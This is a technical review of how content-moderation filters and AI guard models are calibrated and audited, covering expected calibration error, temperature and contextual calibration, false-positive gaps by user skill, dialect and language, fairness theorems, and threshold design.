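Suppose a similarity of 0.29 is 20 times as common among harmful pictures as among harmless ones. A picture with this similarity then has a 17% chance of being harmful on a service where 1% of uploads are harmful, and a 69% chance where 10% are. The same picture gets the same similarity on both services, so no fixed conversion from similarity to probability can be right for both.

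Even a curve fitted to labelled examples, such as p = 1/(1 + e^(−(as + b))), applies only to services whose uploads resemble those examples. The word "calibrated" can also mislead, because Ding and colleagues use it for FlexGuard's 0-to-100 scores, where 60 is a level of severity, not a 60% chance of harm.

### How well calibrated guard models are

A guard model comes closer to producing a probability, because it is trained to choose between labels. Its harm probability is usually a softmax over two words, such as "safe" and "unsafe". Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine guard models on 12 benchmarks. Average expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 14.4% (WildGuard) to 28.5% for prompts, and from 11.4% (MD-Judge) to 28.0% for answers. On one set of prompts, most predictions by Llama Guard, Llama Guard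 3 and WildGuard had a confidence above 90%. On prompts altered by jailbreak attacks, which try to get around a chatbot's safety training, the six models that could classify prompts had ECEs between 34.9% and 69.3%.

That study, published at a conference in 2025, describes guard models from 2023 and 2024. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) measured 13 guards, including newer ones. Its results for five of them are below, in per cent. The ranking measure is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 100 for a perfect ranking.

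| Guard model | Average ECE | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B (their own) | 8.8 | 92.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 9.5 | 87.3 |
| WildGuard 7B | 10.9 | 92.7 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 12.7 | 84.1 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.8 | 94.1 |

Of these five guards, Qwen3Guard ranked items best but had the worst calibration. Llama Guard 4 was worse calibrated than its predecessor, so calibration doesn't reliably improve in newer guards.

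Averages from different studies aren't comparable, because even the same model can get very different results on the same benchmark. Lek and colleagues measured an ECE of 28.8% for the smallest Qwen3Guard on OpenAI's moderation dataset, while *UniGuard* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) reports 4.5%. Lek and colleagues used a strict mode that counts "controversial" content as unsafe, and a different treatment of that label may explain much of the gap. An ECE therefore depends on the data and labelling rule as well as the model.

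Calibration also varies with the format of the content. Pham and colleagues found that this small model's ECE was between 2% and 9% on ordinary prompts and answers, but between 39% and 50% on logs of AI agents' actions and on decisions under unfamiliar written policies. Every public guard they tested had an ECE above 30% on at least one unfamiliar format. They couldn't calculate an ECE for GPT-5.2 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the companies' interfaces didn't provide the necessary probabilities.

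General-purpose models have the same problem when they act as moderators. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) reports ECEs from 12.6% to 36.8% for six open models, most of them released in 2024. OLMo-2-7B had one of the lowest ECEs, at 12.7%, but missed 54% of harmful items, so a developer who chose a moderator by ECE alone could easily pick it.

Another problem is that guards that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict can score nearly everything at zero or one. In one guard Na tested, 99.8% of scores were at those two values. When Na set the threshold to wrongly block only 1% of harmless items, the guard's recall fell to about a tenth of its usual level.

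### Correcting overconfidence

Temperature scaling divides the gap between the model's raw scores for "unsafe" and "safe" by a number T, the temperature in the softmax formula. If T is above 1, every probability moves towards 50%. At T = 2, for example, 98% becomes 87.5%. The developer picks the T that makes the correct labels in a labelled sample most probable.

Temperature scaling doesn't change the order of the items or any verdict at a cutoff of 50%, but it can change verdicts at other cutoffs. If a miss is 10 times as bad as a wrong block, the cutoff is 9.1%. An item with an original probability of 2% would pass, but at T = 2 its corrected probability is 12.5%, so the filter would block it.

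This correction works well when the labelled sample resembles the content the model will classify. Hu fitted a temperature for each general-purpose model on half of the test items and measured the ECE on the rest. The best temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0 and reduced the ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. For Gemma-2-9B, it fell from 16.9% to 3.7%. The ECE of Na's own guard, which gives a verdict without written reasoning, fell from 4.3% to 1.5%.

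Contextual calibration needs no labelled examples. It first gives the model an input with no content, such as a single space, and records the probabilities q_u and q_s that the model assigns to "unsafe" and "safe". Any leaning towards one label must then come from the model and its instructions. The method divides the odds for a real input by the odds for the blank one:

p′_u / p′_s = (p_u / p_s) / (q_u / q_s)

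Suppose a guard gives the blank input a 24.5% chance of being unsafe, and a real prompt 40%. The corrected probability for the prompt is 67%. Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction:

ln(p′_u / p′_s) = ln(p_u / p_s) − ln(q_u / q_s)

This correction is relative to the blank input. With a cutoff of 0.5, the filter blocks a prompt exactly when the prompt's original probability, p_u, exceeds the blank input's probability, q_u. Because q_u is the same for every user, this rule is equivalent to an absolute threshold on p_u, set at q_u. Unlike a task score, q_u doesn't fall when someone writes or draws badly, so the correction doesn't add a dependence on skill. However, it can't remove any such dependence that p_u already has.

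Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on the guards that classify prompts. They fitted each temperature on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts, and applied it to the other benchmarks. The last three columns give the average ECE:

| Guard model | Blank input "unsafe" | Original | Temperature scaling | Contextual calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 24.5% | 28.5% | 26.3% | 25.8% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 1.1% | 22.9% | 22.2% | 20.0% |
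| Llama Guard 3 | 9.5% | 16.1% | 16.1% | 15.4% |
| Aegis Defensive | 70.6% | 22.7% | 22.8% | 21.7% |
| Aegis Permissive | 46.9% | 22.0% | 21.7% | 21.8% |
| WildGuard | 0.5% | 14.4% | 14.0% | 24.1% |

Contextual calibration helped five of the six guards a little but made WildGuard much worse. It gave WildGuard an effective cutoff of 0.5%, low enough to block a lot of harmless content. WildGuard's ECE fell almost to zero on two benchmarks that contain only harmful prompts, but rose from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's dataset, where 69% of the prompts are safe. For answers, contextual calibration raised the average ECE of seven of the nine guards, while temperature scaling lowered it for eight of them, by 0.5 to 3.3 points.

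Temperature scaling helped only a little, partly because the temperature was fitted on XSTest, which differs from the other data. On one set of prompts, the XSTest temperature lowered Llama Guard's expected calibration error from 28.6% to 26.0%, while a temperature fitted on just 100 examples from the same source as the test lowered it to 19.9%.

Pham and colleagues tried both methods on a single guard with unfamiliar formats. Its average ECE was about 30% without correction, 18.5% with temperature scaling and 15.3% with contextual calibration. It fell to 7.9% when they trained the guard on several versions of the same case, such as a prompt and a conversation, and penalised confidence that the other versions didn't support. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) trained guards to be more robust to changes in wording. It reports that this cut the ECE of Llama Guard models by 35–40%, but two sizes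 of Llama Guard 3 still had an ECE between 23% and 29% on one benchmark. Neither paper trained guards on skilled and clumsy versions of the same content, but a developer could try the same approach there.

### Errors that cancel between groups

A filter can be perfectly calibrated overall and wrong for every group of users. Suppose that 1,000 items have a score of 0.6:

| Users | Items | Harmful items | Harmful share | Error in the score |
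|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | 800 | 520 | 65% | 5 points too low |
| Novices | 200 | 80 | 40% | 20 points too high |
| All | 1,000 | 600 | 60% | None |

These items add nothing to the overall ECE. But if a miss and a wrong block are equally bad, the filter should block anything scored above 0.5, so it blocks all 1,000. Among the novices' items, it blocks 120 harmless ones to stop 80 harmful ones, and allowing them all would have done less harm. The error would not matter if a miss were 10 times as bad as a wrong block, because the cutoff would then be 9.1%, below both the novices' actual harm rate of 40% and the score of 65%.

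No formula that uses only the score, including temperature scaling, can correct this, because it would give all 1,000 items the same new value. The developer would need a separate conversion for each group or a score that depends less on skill. With separate conversions, two identical drawings could get different verdicts because of who made them.

Such a gap can arise in two ways. Clumsiness itself may raise the score, as it does when a filter subtracts the task score, or a smaller share of novices' uploads may be harmful. If 10% of practised users' uploads and 3.8% of novices' were harmful, the gap in the table would follow from Bayes' rule even if skill had no effect on how the filter scored a picture. To tell these causes apart, a developer has to compare false positive rates, checking whether harmless work by novices gets high scores more often than harmless work by practised users.

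### A test by skill band

The developer first divides users into a few skill bands, using a measure that doesn't involve the filter. A short tracing exercise would work for a drawing game, and a separate writing test for a chatbot. The task score is unsuitable because a relative threshold already uses it.

For each band, the next step is to draw a random sample of items within a few score ranges, such as 0.5 to 0.7. The sample can include more items from ranges near the threshold, because each range is tested separately. Known harmful items should not be added, because they would change the harmful share that the test measures.

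People then label the items without seeing the score or the skill band. Labellers' beliefs about the author can affect their judgement. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) compared an automated moderation score with readers' judgements of texts containing reclaimed slurs. For two of the three slurs, readers tended to label a text as hate speech less often when they assumed its author belonged to the group the slur targets. Labellers might also judge a drawing differently if they knew a beginner had made it. For clumsy drawings, it would make sense to include labellers who are used to seeing beginners' work.

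For each band and score range, the developer compares the average score with the percentage of items that are harmful and its 95% confidence interval. In the example, the intervals are about 62% to 68% for practised users and 33% to 47% for novices, and neither includes the average score of 60%. If the sample had contained only 20 novice items, 8 of them harmful, the interval would have been about 22% to 61%. The test would then have missed a 20-point error, because that interval includes 60%.

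To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between harmful shares p₁ and p₂ in two bands, at the usual 5% significance level, the developer needs roughly this many labelled items in each:

n = 7.84 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

| Harmful shares in the two bands | Labelled items per band |
|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 95 |
| 60% and 50% | 385 |
| 60% and 55% | 1,530 |

With three bands and three score ranges, detecting differences of about 10 points takes roughly 3,500 labels. Adding ranges requires more labels and increases the risk of false alarms. If a developer makes 15 independent comparisons, each with a 95% interval, there is a 54% chance that at least one will show an error by luck alone. It is better to choose a few ranges in advance or to use wider intervals.

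Comparing the bands' ECEs directly could mislead the developer, because ECE uses absolute gaps, so random errors don't cancel and small samples look worse than large ones. Even if the score were perfectly calibrated, the harmful share in a bin of 20 items scored around 0.6 would differ from the score by about 9 percentage points on average, compared with 1.4 in a bin of 800. The score could therefore look worse calibrated for novices just because there are fewer of them. Even with about 1,400 items, Hu's 95% intervals for the ECE extended around 2 points or more on each side. Hu's results also have no breakdown by user group.

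### A guard compared with Korean readers

*Lost in Refusal* (Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham, 2026) provides some direct evidence that a guard's verdicts can change meaning when the writer changes, though the writer here was a language model. The researchers fine-tuned a small multilingual model on 1,800 harmless examples and then gave it harmful requests. The share of Korean answers flagged by Qwen3Guard rose from 5.2% to 17.9%, averaged over three training runs.

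Native Korean speakers then read answers from one of these runs without knowing whether the original or the retrained model had written them. The guard's count had risen by 14.1 points in this run. Three readers from outside the team found rises of 6.0, 9.6 and 10.4 points, or about 40% to 75% of the guard's figure. A fourth reader, one of the researchers, didn't find a statistically clear rise. So the model probably became less safe, but the guard's figure for the change was too high.

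The share of the model's Korean answers to harmless requests that the guard flagged also rose by 5.5 points. In one set of answers that the fourth reader judged safe, the guard flagged 3 of 148 from the original model and 9 of 135 from the retrained one. A developer who estimated the guard's false positive rate from the original model's answers would have underestimated the rate for the retrained model.

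The retrained model also gave worse answers to ordinary requests, with average quality falling from 6.32 to 5.89 on a scale of 1 to 7. Lower quality may have contributed to the extra flags, but the experiment didn't separate it from other changes in how the model answered, so the result doesn't prove that guards penalise poor writing.

### The missing comparison of the two thresholds

There appears to be no published comparison of how well relative and absolute thresholds are calibrated on a safety task. The closest evidence comes from LLaDA-Guard, which estimates how probable a text would be if its label were "unsafe" and how probable if it were "safe":

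score = ln P(text | unsafe) − ln P(text | safe)

The classifier blocks the text if the score is above zero. A spelling mistake should lower both probabilities, so much of its effect may cancel out, unlike in a perplexity filter. When Lek and colleagues had the same model predict the label directly, its ranking score was 88.9, compared with 91.6 for the difference between the two estimates. However, they had trained the model to compare the two labels, which favours the difference method, and they don't report an expected calibration error (ECE) for the direct version. The method also uses a "safe" label as its reference instead of the user's task, so the result doesn't show how a task-based threshold would treat novices.

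A suitable experiment would apply both rules to the same drawings, with the same version of CLIP and the same labels. Participants would first complete a tracing exercise to measure their skill. Each would then draw 12 prompts, adding a knife to a randomly chosen half of the drawings as a stand-in for harmful content. This would make the "harmful" share equal in every skill band, so any difference in calibration must come from the scores. Participants would also switch between two drawing tools, such as a thin pencil and a thick brush, because the relative threshold should do better when the medium changes.

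Six hundred participants would produce 7,200 drawings. The researchers would use half of the participants to fit this curve:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a s_h − b s_t + c)))

The probability depends only on the harm score when b = 0, as in an absolute threshold, and on the difference between the scores when b = a, as in a relative threshold. The researchers would fit both versions, then compare the predicted probabilities with the actual share of the other 300 participants' drawings that contain a knife, for each skill band and drawing tool. Those 3,600 drawings are roughly enough to detect 10-point differences across three bands and three score ranges, though precision would be somewhat lower because drawings by the same person tend to be alike. Fitting a third version with b left free would show how much of the task score, if any, to subtract.

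## Measuring who is wrongly blocked

Calibration concerns how many of the items with a given score are harmful. A person who has made a harmless drawing cares instead about the chance that the filter will block it. That chance is the false positive rate, which a service can measure separately for beginners and experts.

### An audit by skill band

The audit needs a random sample of everything users submit, including what the filter blocks. A service that deletes blocked drawings at once can't run the audit, because the published drawings it has left include no false positives. The skill bands can come from the same tracing exercise as in the calibration test, and the labelling is again blind.

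Wrong blocks are rare, so it takes less labeling to check every blocked item but only one in 20 of the allowed ones, counting each sampled item 20 times. This gives a good estimate of the false positive rate, because it finds every wrong block and nearly all allowed items are harmless. The estimate of recall is poor, because the sample may contain only a few of the harmful items that got through. Test drawings with a harmful object added, like the knives in the proposed experiment, measure recall in each band better.

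An invented audit might produce these results:

| Skill band | Harmless items | Wrongly blocked | False positive rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 2,000 | 160 | 8.0% | 6.9% to 9.3% |
| Practised | 8,000 | 80 | 1.0% | 0.8% to 1.2% |
| All | 10,000 | 240 | 2.4% | 2.1% to 2.7% |

The overall false positive rate of 2.4% doesn't show the difference between novices and everyone else. Novices made a fifth of the harmless drawings but two-thirds of the wrongly blocked ones. Their false positive rate is 7 percentage points higher than everyone else's (95% interval 5.8 to 8.2), or eight times as high (6.1 to 10.4).

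The intervals in the table come from Wilson's formula, which works well even when blocks are rare. For an observed rate p among n items, with z = 1.96, it is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With 200 novice items and 16 wrong blocks, the rate would still be 8%, but the interval would run from 5.0% to 12.6%. The formula also assumes that the items are independent. If 200 people made the 2,000 novice drawings, the true uncertainty is larger. The developer should then estimate it by resampling whole users instead of single drawings.

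Splitting users into more bands widens the gap expected by chance between the best and worst band, even when the filter treats everyone alike. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, simulated groups with a true error rate of 10% and 100 items each. The expected gap was 3.4 points with two groups, 6.9 with five and 9.2 with ten. To allow for this, a developer can shuffle the band labels among users many times and check how often the shuffled gap is at least as large as the real one. About 200 items per group gave an 80% chance of detecting one group with an error rate 10 points higher than the rest, and detecting a 5-point difference took about 800.

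Novices may also attempt harder prompts, so it is fairest to compare bands on the same prompt. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (Garland, 2026) proposes a similar audit for universities that use software to detect AI-written essays, and recommends repeating it for each type of assignment.

Recall helps diagnose the gap. If the filter also catches a larger share of the novices' harmful drawings, it may be acting as if it had a stricter threshold for them. If it catches the same share or a smaller one, it is worse at telling their harmful drawings from their harmless ones, and changing the threshold won't fix that.

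### Repeat blocks and appeals

In a drawing game, a wrong block may cost a player a minute's work, and a false positive rate of 8% might be tolerable. It matters more if the service punishes people for repeated blocks. Suppose that each user uploads ten harmless drawings and that the errors are independent:

| Wrong blocks in ten drawings | Novice | Practised |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 57% | 10% |
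| At least two | 19% | 0.4% |
| At least three | 4.0% | 0.01% |

If the service suspends an account after three blocks, an innocent novice is about 350 times as likely to be suspended as an innocent practised user, although the false positive rates differ only by a factor of eight. Real errors aren't independent, since a filter that wrongly blocks someone once will probably do so again. Fewer novices would then be wrongly blocked at all, but those who were would tend to be blocked several times. The audit should therefore count wrong blocks per user as well as per drawing. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that two commercial AI detectors had higher false positive rates per applicant than per essay, because each applicant submitted several essays.

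Appeals let a service confirm mistakes with little extra work, but only for users who appeal. Suppose that practised users contest half of their 80 wrong blocks, novices contest a tenth of their 160, and every appeal succeeds. The service would record 40 successful appeals from practised users and 16 from novices, so the filter would seem to wrongly block practised users more often. For each skill band, the service needs to record how many blocks users appeal and how many appeals succeed, and compare both with the random sample. There appear to be no published figures on repeat blocks or appeals by users' skill.

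### Writers working in a second language

There also appears to be no published audit of a safety filter by skill. Some of the nearest evidence comes from AI-text detectors, which estimate whether a person or a language model wrote a text. Like safety filters, these detectors apply a cutoff to a score that can depend on how well someone writes. However, a false positive from a detector means falsely accusing a writer of using AI, rather than of writing something harmful.

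In the best-known study, from 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven AI-text detectors on 91 essays that Chinese students had written for TOEFL, an English exam, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The average false positive rate was 61.3% for the exam essays and 5.1% for the American ones. According to *Who Wrote This?* (2026), 89 of the 91 exam essays were flagged by at least one detector, and 18 were flagged by all seven. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the exam essays, their average false positive rate fell to 11.6%, so AI assistance made them less likely to be flagged as AI-written. This drop is stronger evidence that style matters than the gap between the two groups of students, who also differed in age and wrote for different tests. *Who Wrote This?* warns that the figures may not apply to current detectors.

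*Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) repeated the test in Czech and got a different result. It measured entropy, the logarithm of perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text. The TOEFL essays had lower entropy than the American children's essays (2.50 versus 2.99), but essays by learners of Czech had higher entropy than those by native schoolchildren (3.48 versus 3.19). A small vocabulary makes text more predictable, while grammatical mistakes make it less so. In Czech, which has more complex word forms than English, the mistakes had the larger effect. A filter that blocks high-perplexity text would therefore tend to block learners of Czech more often than native schoolchildren, but TOEFL writers less often than American children.

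Al Ali and colleagues found no systematic bias against non-native writers in three kinds of detector. The simplest, which used word counts, flagged 8.7% of 450 essays by learners and 6.2% of 450 by native children. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −1 to 6 points, so the test doesn't rule out a moderate gap. The same detector flagged 80.2% of thesis abstracts written before ChatGPT existed, so the kind of text mattered far more.

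Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, compared 135,389 academic manuscripts by non-native writers with versions edited by native speakers at Wordvice, a company where one of the researchers works. This changed the quality of the writing while keeping the author and content the same, much as Louis and Higgins did by correcting spelling. On manuscripts from before ChatGPT, 13 detectors had false positive rates ranging from 0% to 100%. Editing lowered one detector's rate from 16.7% to 7.6% but raised another's from 25.2% to 31.6%. The study can't measure bias against non-native writers because it has no native writers for comparison, but it shows that polishing a text can raise or lower its chance of being flagged, depending on the detector.

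School grade is closer to a measure of skill. *BAID* (Basu, Zhang and Raheja, 2025) tested four detectors on human-written essays by American students. Three had lower recall for grade 8 than for grade 12, but the fourth had much higher recall for grade 8 (0.34 versus 0.02). All four had lower recall for English learners, for example 0.77 versus 0.85 with the detector Desklib. The paper treats low recall as a risk that a detector will mistake human writing for AI writing, but it doesn't define recall clearly enough to convert it into a false positive rate.

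Some detectors rarely flag human writing as AI-written. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* reports very low false positive rates for the commercial detectors GPTZero and Pangram on admissions essays from before ChatGPT, but its error tables don't break the rates down by applicants' language. GPTZero's rate per essay rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" verdicts and accepted lower-confidence ones. HEPI's *AI detectors and the fairness gap*, an overview of the evidence for universities, mentions a study that found no false positives among 160 genuine assignments. The 95% Wilson interval for that result includes true rates of up to 2.3%.

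### Dialects and languages

Toxicity classifiers, which score how abusive a text is, are closer to safety filters. In 2019, Maarten Sap and colleagues found that models trained on common hate-speech datasets labeled tweets in African American English as offensive up to twice as often as other tweets. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) tested a widely used model, toxic-bert. The model's average toxicity score for African American English was 1.8 times its score for Standard American English, and its average "identity hate" score was 8.8 times as high.

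A ratio of average scores doesn't show how many harmless texts a filter would block. If the cutoff is 0.5, a text whose score rises 1.8-fold from 0.01 to 0.018 is still allowed, but one whose score rises by the same ratio from 0.3 to 0.54 is blocked. Ghimire points out that a seemingly neutral threshold can turn a biased score into discrimination.

The problem also affects reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on texts in African American Language and matching texts in mainstream English. The models' accuracy in predicting human preferences was about 4% lower on average for the African American Language texts. Reward models don't block posts, so this is weaker evidence about filters than Ghimire's test.

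Sabadin and colleagues measured both kinds of error in eleven languages. Their harmless items were sentences that resemble hate speech, such as a reply that quotes an insult in order to condemn it. Their harmful items expressed hatred without slurs or profanity. A multilingual toxicity classifier flagged 39–62% of the harmless sentences, depending on the language, and missed 19–54% of the hateful ones. The table compares it with two guard models in four of the languages:

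| Language | Classifier: harmless flagged / hate missed | Qwen3Guard 8B | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 52% / 42% | 26% / 9% | 61% / 1% |
| German | 52% / 40% | 31% / 16% | 65% / 6% |
| Arabic | 44% / 52% | 29% / 63% | 69% / 16% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 58% / 19% | 20% / 77% | 57% / 40% |

An audit that reports only false positives would miss a classifier's failure to detect hate. Qwen3Guard wrongly flagged the fewest harmless sentences in Hindi, but it also missed 77% of the hate. A keyword list flagged none of the harmless Hindi sentences and missed all of the hate, because it contained no Hindi words in Latin script. PolyGuard made both kinds of error more often in Arabic than in English.

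These rates are much higher than ordinary users would experience, because the harmless sentences were deliberately difficult. The guard models were also built to screen requests to chatbots, not to moderate hate speech. All three researchers work for or advise a company that develops moderation software, though they tested only open systems, not the company's product.

Other studies also found that guards do worse in some languages with less training data. Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026), in *To Lie or Not to Lie?*, translated requests for false news articles into eight languages. Llama Guard 3 flagged 42.6% of the requests in English, only 9.1% in Igbo, and 50.3% in Urdu. The test contained no harmless requests, so the higher rate in Urdu could reflect better detection or a greater tendency to flag any request. Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025), in *SEA-SafeguardBench*, tested 20 models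 on prompts that native speakers had written or checked. Average ranking scores, out of 100, were 5.4 to 6.1 points lower in Southeast Asian languages than in English. These scores measure ranking across all thresholds, so adjusting the threshold wouldn't remove the difference.

The pattern isn't universal. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots' own refusals instead of separate filters. Of 61 model configurations, 22 were more likely to give unsafe answers in English than in languages with less training data.

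The figures above measure the effects of language and dialect, and a dialect isn't a failed attempt at the standard language. They therefore can't be used to estimate how often a filter would block a clumsy drawing. They are still relevant because they show that changing the form of a text can change a filter's decision even when the content is the same, and that the direction and size of the effect vary between systems. The audit's labels may also be biased. Sap and colleagues found that annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when told its likely dialect. If reviewers mistake clumsy drawings for harmful ones, the audit will count some wrong blocks as correct.

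### If novices break the rules more often

A service might reply that its filter blocks more novices because they upload more harmful content. On its own, this explains only why the filter blocks a larger share of their uploads, since the false positive rate counts only harmless items. But Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives a formula that connects the two. With π for the harmful share of a group's uploads and PPV for the share of blocks that are correct:

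false positive rate = π/(1 − π) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × recall

If two groups have the same PPV and recall, their false positive rates differ by the same factor as their odds of harm, π/(1 − π).

This makes the objection testable. Suppose 1% of practised users' uploads are harmful. For the difference in harm to explain the whole eightfold gap, about 7.5% of novices' uploads would have to be harmful. If the audit finds 1.5%, equal PPV and recall would produce only a 1.5-fold gap. The rest would have to come from higher recall for novices or from a lower PPV, meaning that a larger share of their blocks are mistakes.

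Chouldechova developed the argument in response to a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Among those who didn't reoffend, the tool rated black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Its defenders replied, also correctly, that a high-risk rating was about equally likely to be right for both groups. In the data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With those rates, equal PPV would have made the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants, even if recall had been equal.

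Equal PPV at one cutoff is not the same as calibration at every score. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general result about calibrated scores. For a content filter, their three conditions are:

- the score is calibrated within each group;
- harmless items have the same average score in both groups;
- harmful items have the same average score in both groups.

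All three can hold only if the groups have the same share of harmful items or the score predicts harm perfectly.

The proof is short. Let x be the average score of harmless items and y that of harmful items, both the same in the two groups. In a calibrated group, the average score of all items equals the harmful share:

π = πy + (1 − π)x

This rearranges to:

π/(1 − π) = x/(1 − y)

The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so π must also be the same. The exception is x = 0 and y = 1, where division is impossible and prediction is perfect. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that nearly satisfying all three conditions requires either nearly equal shares of harm or nearly perfect prediction.

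The last two conditions concern average scores, whereas a filter's error rates depend on how many items cross the threshold. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) examines whether decisions based on a calibrated score can have equal error rates, and presents an algorithm for making such decisions. Equalising the error rates generally means giving up some of the most accurate decisions. Calibration and equal error rates are therefore sometimes compatible, but a service shouldn't expect an ordinary calibrated score with one threshold to provide both.

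When harm rates differ, even a well-calibrated filter may be unable to avoid some gap in false positives. The theorem doesn't justify a gap of any particular size or a filter that isn't calibrated. In the proposed knife experiment, every skill band has the same share of harmful drawings, so the theorem wouldn't rule out any of the three conditions.

Equal false positive rates can also be a misleading target. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) notes that adding harmless cases lowers a group's rate without changing the number of mistakes. If novices uploaded another 2,000 blank canvases and the filter allowed them all, the novices' rate would fall from 8% to 4%, but the filter would still have wrongly blocked 160 drawings. It is therefore better to compare similar work on the same prompts and to report the number of people affected alongside the rates.

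### Comparing the remedies

The most direct remedy is to make the score depend less on skill. A filter could subtract only part of the task score or use a neutral reference. For text, it could correct the spelling first, which helped learners in Louis and Higgins's test. The same rule applies to everyone, and the service doesn't need to know a user's skill when it makes a decision. The service still has to repeat the audit afterwards, because Park and colleagues found that polishing a text can raise or lower its score.

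If the score doesn't contain enough information, no threshold can solve the problem. Let D be the largest difference that any rule using the available information could achieve between recall and the false positive rate for novices' work. Then:

false positive rate ≥ recall − D

Garland proves this for AI detectors, where D is the total variation distance between a group's writing and AI text, but the proof does not depend on detecting authorship. If D is 0.82, a filter that catches 90% of novices' harmful drawings must block at least 8% of their harmless ones. Catching more harmful drawings while blocking fewer harmless ones requires a larger D, which could come from a newer image model or a recording of how the player made the drawing.

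Separate thresholds give each group its own cutoff without changing the score. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (2026) describes such a method for a medical risk score. The method chooses the thresholds that minimise overall error while keeping the gap in error rates between groups within a set tolerance. *Group-Aware Threshold Adaptation for Fair Classification* (Jang, Shi and Wang, 2021) presents another method, which needs only an estimate of the score distribution, so it can work with many existing models.

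Raising the novices' threshold to block fewer harmless drawings can let many more harmful ones through. Suppose that the scores of novices' harmless and harmful drawings are normally distributed with equal spread, and that the filter catches 90% of the harmful ones. Raising the threshold until the false positive rate falls from 8% to 1% would reduce that 90% to about 64%. A practised user who wants to upload something harmful could also trace badly on purpose to get the more lenient threshold. And when fixed thresholds can't meet the target exactly, the medical method may involve choosing between thresholds at random, so the same score could lead to different decisions. Any of this would be hard to explain to a user whose drawing was blocked when an identical one wasn't.

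Human review is more promising when the number of blocks is small. If the filter also correctly blocked 100 harmful items in the invented audit, a person would have to check 340 drawings out of roughly 10,000. If reviewers reversed nine in ten of the wrong blocks in each band, the false positive rates would fall to 0.8% for novices and 0.1% for practised users. Novices would still be eight times as likely to be wrongly blocked, but the gap would shrink from 7 percentage points to 0.7. Reviewing only blocked items does not improve recall, and reviewers have to be as good at judging clumsy drawings as skilled ones. For languages that a system handles poorly, Sabadin and colleagues similarly recommend sending uncertain cases to reviewers who speak them.

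Relying on appeals is cheaper, but it leaves users to find the mistakes. A chatbot user whose question was blocked for bad writing may struggle to write a convincing appeal. A button that requests a review without an explanation would help, and so would an automatic review after a user's second block. With the false positive rates in the invented audit and a rule that closes accounts after three blocks, the automatic review would have a person check the case before an innocent novice lost their account.

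## Choosing one design or combining them

Human review and appeals deal with wrong blocks after they happen. The choice of rule affects how many there are and who is affected. The six questions below are in order. The first three can rule out the user's task as a reference, the fourth helps to decide between an absolute threshold and some other reference, and the last two concern where to put the threshold.

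### Six questions

1. Is there an assigned task? Without one, the choice is between an absolute threshold and a neutral reference such as "a drawing". If users write the task themselves, the answer should count as no, because a request for something harmful raises the task score of a picture that shows it.
2. Does skill vary widely? If so, subtracting the task score will probably add more variation than it removes, and beginners will suffer most of the extra false positives. If users are about equally skilled, the task can still serve as a reference.
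3. Can harmful content also fit the task? In a drawing game it nearly always can, since a player can draw the prompt and add something to it. A relative threshold based on the task then misses the best-executed harmful pictures. It works better when harmful uploads ignore the task, as when someone uses a homework form to share pornography.
4. Do media or baselines vary? If every picture comes from the same drawing tool, an absolute threshold is the simplest choice and the easiest to explain. If uploads include phone photos, pencil sketches and pixel art, a single τ will be too strict for some and too lenient for others, which favours a reference that shifts with the medium.
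5. What do a miss and a wrong block cost? The costs determine the cutoff, through the cost formula. They also depend on what the service does with a flagged item. An hour's delay does less harm than an accusation, so changing the consequence may be cheaper than improving the filter.
6. Are there labelled data? With none, a developer can only borrow a threshold, and should send flagged items to a person instead of blocking them. A few hundred labels are enough for a rough threshold. Ding and colleagues, for example, tuned theirs on a validation set of 400. Fitting a rule with several weights and checking it for each skill band takes thousands.

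A relative threshold based on the task is therefore the best choice only in fairly narrow circumstances, such as on a site where professional illustrators answer a fixed brief in any medium they like and the harmful uploads are mostly spam.

### Requiring both rules, or either

A developer who can't decide between the two thresholds could use both. Blocking only when both rules fire is the same as taking the higher of the two limits, and blocking when either fires is the same as taking the lower:

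both: block if s_h > max(τ, s_t + m)

either: block if s_h > min(τ, s_t + m)

On the four invented drawings, with τ = 0.25 and m = 0, the absolute threshold blocked C and D and the relative one blocked B. Requiring both rules to fire would therefore block nothing. That clears B, which is clumsy, and D, which uses an unusual medium, but it misses C, the only harmful drawing. Blocking when either rule fires catches C but also blocks B and D.

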